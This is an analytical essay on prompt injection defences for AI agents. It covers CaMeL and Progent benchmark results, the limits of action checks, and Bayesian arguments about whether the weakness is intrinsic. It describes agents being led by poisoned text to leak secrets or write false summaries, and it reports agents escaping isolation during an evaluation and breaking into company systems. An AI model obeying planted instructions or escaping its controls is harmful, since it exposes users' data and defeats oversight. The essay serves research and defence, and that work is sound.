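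CaMeL, a design from 2025, works out a plan from the user's request and keeps untrusted text from changing it. An interpreter carries out the plan, labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it, and checks the labels before any tool runs. Narisetty and colleagues report CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking and similar tasks with 629 attack cases. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens, and developers have to rebuild an agent to use it.

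Progent, also from 2025, checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. Developers can add it to an existing agent without changing the agent's code. A language model writes the rules for each task, and an attacker might fool that model. In its designers' tests, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark.

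Most of these results, like the early results for the twelve broken defences, come from tests against fixed attacks. Narisetty and colleagues warn that nobody has run a common, independent set of adaptive tests on this class of defences. Progent's designers did try adaptive attacks on the model that writes Progent's rules, and about 0.5% to 4.2% succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues repeated these attacks with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the rule-writer.

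| Tasks | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Adaptive attack success, Progent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |

The office tasks can't be used to judge Progent's security, because no attack succeeded there even without a defence. On the messaging tasks, Progent also stopped the agent from doing much of its proper work, and an agent that does less will carry out fewer of an attacker's instructions too. The banking result is more convincing, since attacks succeeded a tenth as often while the agent completed as many tasks as before. The defended agent made about 15 times as many language model calls per task.

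The adaptive attack did no better on average than the standard one, but the test was weak. Narisetty and colleagues wrote just one adaptive attack by hand, and suspect that the changes meant to deceive the rule-writer also made the agent less likely to obey. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this approach, but they openly acknowledge that the experiment proves little.

### What outside checks cannot cover

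Some tasks require an agent to act on untrusted text. A user might ask an assistant to read an email and, if it is an invitation, add the event to a calendar. The assistant could not do this under a policy of ignoring the email's contents. The usual safeguard is to ask the user to approve each action, but people who see many such requests start approving them without reading them.

Checks on actions also don't prevent misleading text. If a poisoned document makes an assistant write a false summary, the assistant has taken no forbidden action. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this problem from its scope. It also reports ways that private information can leak from CaMeL indirectly, without breaking any of the rules CaMeL enforces.

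The policy itself may be wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on a coding assistant that asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could send data elsewhere. Its developers had mistakenly exempted one such command, which an attacker could use to steal secrets from a programmer's computer. Turning users' ordinary-language requests into exact rules for every task is an open research problem.

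The program that enforces the policy is also ordinary software, so it can have the usual flaws of large programs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during an evaluation and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No outsider had tricked them with a prompt injection. An enforcement program therefore has to withstand a capable model that is trying to get around it, which is a good reason to keep the program small enough to verify.

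### Can prompt injection be solved?

OpenAI says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Narisetty and colleagues). Anthropic presented its results for Opus 4.5 as progress rather than a solution. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security organisation OWASP, called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem at a security conference in June 2026. Fogel argued that models read everything as one sequence of tokens and have no reliable way to enforce who may give instructions. Fogel recommended more effort to limit the damage from successful attacks.

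*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. The evidence is mainly the record of image classifiers and language models. As with the image defences, that record is stronger evidence that the next defence will fail than that such defences will fail in every future model, so the claim remains a conjecture.

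*Position*, a 2026 paper subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress", argues that research on attacks and defences made slow progress even on small changes to images, and that language models pose problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. The difficulty of evaluation affects most of the figures in this section, because a falling success rate may only mean that the attacks are out of date. But it is hard to explain in that way why the time experts need for a successful attack has risen from minutes to hours, so the subtitle seems too strong for the models that companies deploy, even if it is true of the research.

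The success of parameterised queries in databases gives some support to the view that separating instructions from data by design could work in language models. The comparison is limited because a customer's name never needs to act as a command. People often want an assistant to follow instructions that someone else wrote, such as the steps in a manual or a florist's request to confirm a date. Identifying the florist as the source doesn't establish whether the user would want the assistant to act on the request.

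That part of the difficulty comes from the task, so human assistants face it too, and a new architecture would inherit it. This doesn't mean attackers will always be able to make an agent do something seriously harmful. A user can let an assistant confirm deliveries but make it impossible for the assistant to send money, and no email could change that if the checking program worked. If separation by design is as strong as its supporters expect, systems like CaMeL and Progent should hold when well-funded attackers study and target them directly, as Nasr and colleagues did with the twelve earlier defences.

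## Weighing track records against architectural arguments

Nobody knows yet whether prompt injection is intrinsic to language models, but we can compare it with older universal failures. The table lists it alongside ten other cases.

| Case | Kind of failure | Independence of the attempts | Cause known? | Scope of any theorem | Working system outside the class? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
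| Perceptrons | Capability | Low | Yes, from 1969 | One layer of restricted tests | Yes, ordinary programs | Limit holds for that class; layered networks escaped it |
| One-pass transformers | Capability | Low | Yes, fixed number of layers | One pass, limited precision; partly conjectural | Yes, ordinary programs | Writing out steps avoids the limit |
| Language models on arithmetic and expert tests | Capability | Low, shared errors | Partly: training and faulty tests | None that applies | Yes, people and programs | Mostly overcome |
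| Image classifiers | Robustness | Low, many hid the gradient | Partly | Evenly spread data, unlike photographs | Perhaps human vision | Next defence usually fell; robust accuracy rose slowly |
| Go programs | Robustness | Low | No | None | Yes, human players | Undecided; weakness survived one change of architecture |
| Knapsack ciphers | Robustness | Low, same disguise | Yes | Low-density lists | Yes, RSA | Nearly all fell |
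| Hash functions like MD4 | Robustness | Low, shared plan | Partly | None about collisions | Not until SHA-3 | SHA-2 has held |
| Program obfuscation | Robustness | Low, three families of maps | Yes, the zero test | Strong goal only | Not until 2020, and too slow to use | Weak goal possible if three assumptions hold |
| Memory errors in C | Robustness | Moderate | Yes, unchecked memory access | None | Yes, safer languages | Nearly gone in new code that uses those languages |
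| Compiler bugs | Robustness | High | Partly | None | Yes, CompCert | No wrong translations found in the proved stages |
| Prompt injection | Robustness | Low | Suspected | Disputed proof with several exclusions | Only for databases | Undecided |

Developers have found ways around all three capability failures, although the theorems still hold for the restricted systems they cover. Robustness failures have lasted longer. Designers who overcame one had usually changed what the attackers relied on. SHA-2's designers, for example, changed how a message enters the steps. Designers gained little when they only made the known attack harder, by hiding a gradient or repeating a disguise.

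Independent failures do not imply that a class of systems has an intrinsic weakness. The compilers' bugs were the most independent failures in the table, yet one compiler avoided most of them. A working system outside the class is also a poor guide to the class, because it proves only that the task can be done. RSA's decades of use, for example, were not evidence that knapsack ciphers were secure.

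These cases are not a random sample, so counting the rows does not give a base rate. A weakness that lasts for years attracts papers, while one that disappears with the next model is soon forgotten. Embarrassingly wrong forecasts are also easier to find than dull ones that came true.

### How many failures it takes

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a record of failures with whatever else a forecaster believes. Suppose that if a weakness is intrinsic, every attempt to remove it fails, and that if it is contingent, each independent attempt overcomes it with probability p. In the contingent case, n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A run of n failures is therefore 1/(1 − p)ⁿ times as likely if the weakness is intrinsic, and the odds change by that factor:

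new odds = old odds × 1/(1 − p)ⁿ

The odds are the probability that the weakness is intrinsic divided by the probability that it isn't. A forecaster who starts at 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If p, the chance that an attempt would succeed if the weakness weren't intrinsic, is 0.1, twelve failures multiply the odds by 1/0.9¹², or 3.5. The new odds are 0.89, a probability of 47%. But if the twelve attempts were so alike that they count as three independent ones, the factor is 1.37 and the probability rises only to 26%.

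Unlike Laplace's rule, this calculation gives some probability to an intrinsic weakness from the start. The result then depends heavily on p.

| Chance p that an attempt overcomes a contingent weakness | After 12 independent failures | After 12 failures worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 32% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 67% |

p depends on how hard the problem is and how well people tried. For a dozen strong teams, each with a different and sensible plan, p might be 0.3, and their failures would be nearly conclusive. The image defences that only hid the gradient had almost no chance of removing the weakness. Even thirty independent failures of that sort, with p at 0.01, would raise the probability only from 20% to 25%.

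The formula also assumes that testers would notice a success. Models scored zero on the impossible River Crossing puzzles, but any model would have, so those zeros should not change the odds. Robustness tests tend to overstate success, because a weak attack makes a vulnerable system look robust.

An architectural argument changes the odds in one step. Suppose someone publishes a proof that the weakness is intrinsic, and the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the proof is correct and its conditions hold. If the proof fails or doesn't apply, the forecaster stays at 20%. The probability is now 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%, which multiplies the odds by six. At a p of 0.1, it would take about 17 independent failures to do the same. If a reader then finds a fatal gap in the proof, the forecaster goes back to 20%.

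### Forecasting a new design

Most people want to know whether a particular new system will fail, rather than whether every possible member of its class must. That depends on whether the system shares the cause of the earlier failures:

probability of failure = s·q + (1 − s)·b

Here s is the chance that the new system shares the cause, q is the failure rate of systems that share it, and b is the failure rate of systems that don't.

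Suppose a future language model labels every token with its source, in a way that outside text cannot alter. To use invented but plausible numbers, say there is a 60% chance that it still has whatever makes today's models obey planted instructions, and that attackers would break it 95% of the time if it does and 40% of the time if it doesn't. The probability that they break it is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 73%.

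Further tests of existing models would mainly improve the estimate of q. If they raised it from 95% to 99%, the answer would rise to 75%. An architectural argument affects s. If someone showed that the labels very probably remove the cause, so that s fell to 20%, the answer would drop to 51%. If someone proved that labelled models have the same weakness, s would be 100% and the answer 95%.

Even with the good news, the new model has about a 50% chance of failing, because b is high. b is often high for robustness failures, since attackers can use any flaw they find. Android's new code, for example, has hardly any memory errors but still has other kinds of flaw. A capability failure is more likely to have one main obstacle. With b at 10% and everything else the same, lowering s from 60% to 20% would cut the probability of failure from 61% to 27%.

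The probability that a new design will fail is b + s(q − b), where s is the probability that it shares the cause of past failures, q is the probability of failure if it does, and b is the probability of failure if it doesn't. When b is high and close to q, almost any design will fail, whether or not it shares the old cause. When b is small, the probability of failure depends mostly on s, which nobody can estimate without looking at how the system works.

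### Successful theories that turned out to be false

In 1823 Jean Louis Prevost and Jean Baptiste Dumas tried and failed to isolate the colouring matter of blood. They wrote that this gave them "almost the certainty that one will never be able to find it". Forty years later, chemists had isolated and analysed haemoglobin, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*. The physiologist Charles Richet used the story in 1895 to argue that nobody can reasonably claim science will always fail to answer a given question.

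Others have drawn gloomier lessons from the history of science. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) lists a dozen once-successful theories whose central concepts, as far as anyone can now tell, refer to nothing real. One of them held that light was carried by a substance called the optical aether. That theory predicted a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow, which was later observed. Laudan thought that for every successful theory whose terms referred to something real, there were half a dozen whose terms did not. Many readers have concluded that today's successful theories are probably false too, an argument known as the pessimistic induction.

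Security researchers reason in much the same way about a new defence. It has passed its designers' tests, but so had the earlier defences, and attackers broke those.

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, replied that such a history doesn't show that success is a bad test of truth, because true theories may have been rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the reply with numbers. Suppose one theory in 50 is true, every true theory succeeds, and 5% of false ones do. Out of 1,000 theories, 20 are true and successful, while 49 are false and successful. Most successful theories are then false, even though success is a good enough test that 95% of false theories fail it.

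Experts examined 32 image defences in three studies, and two held up. Two explanations fit this result. One is that one defence in 16 is sound and the designers' tests pass everything. The other is that only one in 300 is sound and the tests wrongly pass one bad defence in 20. This result alone doesn't show which is right, but Carlini's account of how carelessly people tested their own defences makes the first more plausible.

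Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, objects that Lewis's reply requires a count of all the theories that were both false and unsuccessful, and nobody can say which proposals to include. Nobody knows how many defences have been tried either, because many fail in the laboratory and are never published.

Saatsi also discusses a mistake described by another philosopher, Lange. Suppose a company's ten-member board has changed 240 times in ten years, but nine members have stayed throughout and only the tenth seat has changed hands. A new member who knew only the number of changes might wrongly expect most of the board to be gone within a year. Saatsi thinks this doesn't undermine Laudan's argument, which is about whether success indicates truth, not when a theory will be replaced. Forecasts about future models do involve timing, so they are open to the mistake. A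 long list of broken obfuscators, for example, came largely from repairs to the same three families of maps.

Laudan's list was not a random sample either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Mizrahi drew 40 theories at random from a collection of 124 and found that scientists still accepted 72% of them and had abandoned 15%. These figures probably overstate how well theories last, because scientists may yet abandon some of the ones they accept now. In *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, which defends a related argument for trusting successful theories, Henderson (2017) argues more generally that accusing someone of ignoring a base rate assumes the cases were drawn at random from some population, and often they were not.

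### When failing to find something is evidence

Prevost and Dumas were wrong to be almost certain, but their failure was still some evidence. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) worked out when this kind of evidence counts. They had in mind theories that physicists cannot yet test directly, such as string theory. Some physicists trust string theory partly because nobody has found a good alternative despite a long search.

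The proof treats the number of possible alternatives to a theory as unknown. If there are few, scientists are more likely to find none, and the theory is more likely to be right, in the sense of agreeing with all past and future observations. Finding no alternative therefore makes it more likely that the theory is right.

This assumes that the difficulty of the problem is unrelated to the number of alternatives, and that the failed search gives no further information about the theory once someone knows that number. It also assumes that nobody is certain in advance that the number is infinite, since no search could then change their mind.

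For an AI weakness, the alternatives are designs that would lack it. If there are none, the weakness is intrinsic. Failing to find such a design is evidence that none exists, which is consistent with the odds formula.

The same failure is also evidence that the problem is hard. Dawid and colleagues admit that it may support this explanation more strongly, which weakens the argument. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a weakness is intrinsic, 40% that it is contingent and fairly easy to remove (p = 0.3), and 40% that it is contingent but very hard to remove (p = 0.01).

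| Hypothesis | Before | After 12 independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 20% | 36% |
| Contingent, fairly easy | 40% | 1% |
| Contingent, very hard | 40% | 63% |

The failures have almost ruled out an easy remedy. They have also made an intrinsic weakness more likely, but a hard problem is still the best explanation. A forecaster who ignored the possibility of a hard problem and used a p of 0.3 throughout would have ended up assigning a 95% probability to an intrinsic weakness.

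In a summary for a general audience, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger accept that the support may be negligible and that an unsuccessful search alone can't settle how strong it is. The philosopher Tushar Menon argues that the support is significant only for someone who starts with implausible beliefs about the number of alternatives. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, answers that the necessary beliefs are plausible in a successful research field.

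Dawid and colleagues suggest looking at how similar theories in the same research programme have fared. For AI weaknesses, the equivalent is how often people have removed similar ones. A persistent weakness is stronger evidence of a real limit in a field that usually succeeds. Developers have overcome so many capability failures within a year or two that one which survived a dozen serious and varied attempts would be quite good evidence of such a limit. Another failed defence against adversarial images is much weaker evidence, because progress has been so slow that people would expect it to fail whether or not a robust network is possible.

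### How forecasts have turned out

Forecasting contests give some idea of whether people are too pessimistic about AI progress. In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group ran one in which forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
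| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2, video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within its range, but it was the only score lower than forecast. Someone who repeated the leading 2020 result for CIFAR-10, 65.87%, would have missed by less than a point. The same method would have missed by more than 43 points on MATH, where the best score was 6.9% when the forecasters made their predictions.

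Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared several groups' later forecasts for mathematics and exam questions. The least accurate came from the contest's own forecasters and from superforecasters, people with strong records on questions of all kinds. In mid-2022, superforecasters in a separate tournament initially gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score would pass 55% by 2024, but it reached 69.6% in 2023. AI specialists in that tournament, Steinhardt, and the public forecasting site Metaculus all did better.

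That tournament had 169 participants, and its organisers have since scored the questions that could be settled by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Participants greatly overestimated progress on clean hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount.

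Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and another that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about rare events or things that change slowly.

Forecasts of capabilities had improved by 2025, at least among people who expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 such forecasters, half of whom thought machines would outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their median was too high for a test of software repairs (88% against an actual 80.9%) and too low for a test of hacking skill (62% against an actual 82%). Some guessed low on hacking because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores.

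AI capabilities still exceed many expert forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an April and May 2026 survey about the length of software tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI can complete with 80% success. Experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its agents had solved one, on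 the equations of fluid flow, and that it had verified their work with Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. Few of the experts would have expected such an announcement as early as 2026.

Even people who follow AI closely make this mistake. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes its writer's January prediction that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months that prediction was in doubt, and by early March a forecast about the length of software tasks already looked too cautious.

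So forecasters have often set p too low for capability failures. There is much less evidence about robustness. Steinhardt's follow-up doesn't cover it, and all five benchmarks in Epoch AI's survey measure capabilities. The finding that forecasters expected too much robustness therefore comes from one benchmark in one year, though the slow rise in robust accuracy since then is consistent with it.

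### The case for trusting the record

A record of failures is evidence even when nobody understands the cause. Experts distrusted knapsack ciphers before Shamir explained how to break the original one, and they were right. Most designers of image defences were wrong about why their methods seemed to work. Minsky and Papert proved deep theorems about perceptrons but still guessed badly about networks with more layers. Since even able researchers can be misled by their own reasoning, a forecaster should be slow to let a clever argument outweigh thirty broken systems.

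Tests also examine the whole system, including the parts that an argument doesn't cover. CompCert's proof did not cover the stage that reads a program, and testers found bugs there. Similarly, a design might provably keep an email's text from changing an assistant's plan and still lose data because its list of permitted commands is badly written.

The case for relying on the track record is strongest when the next system closely resembles the last ones and the decision is urgent. A company that has to choose an email assistant this month should assume that attackers can fool it, whatever its designers say about the architecture. Wrongly trusting the assistant could do far more harm than wrongly restricting it for a few months. The simple rules that beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament also support relying on the record over short periods, because predicting no change means assuming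 the record will continue.

### The case for trusting the argument

Correlation limits how much any track record can establish. If the results of different models have a correlation of 0.4, no number of failures is worth more than 2.5 independent ones. At a p of 0.1, 2.5 independent failures can raise the probability of an intrinsic weakness only from 20% to 25%. The published proof in the earlier example raised it to 60%, even though the forecaster gave the proof only an even chance of being right. Kish's correction is only approximate here, but the proof would still raise the probability more even if the correction were off by a good deal.

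An architectural argument can also apply to systems that nobody has built. A one-paragraph proof shows that a perceptron of limited order can never compute parity on large inputs, which no amount of testing could have shown. The proof's conditions also indicate which changes might help. Similarly, anyone who understood the attacks on SHA-1 could see that SHA-2's designers had changed the part those attacks relied on. A count of collisions in related hash functions would have given no reason to treat SHA-2 differently.

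Track records also go out of date, especially for capabilities. Models solved very few of the hardest FrontierMath problems at first, but almost all of them fourteen months later. Forecasters had no argument that transformers couldn't solve those problems, and they should have given that more weight than the low scores.

This case depends on people's ability to check whether an argument's conditions hold, which can take a long time. Shafahi and colleagues published their theorem about adversarial examples in 2018, but the measurements showing how far real images are from meeting the theorem's limit on density came out in 2026.
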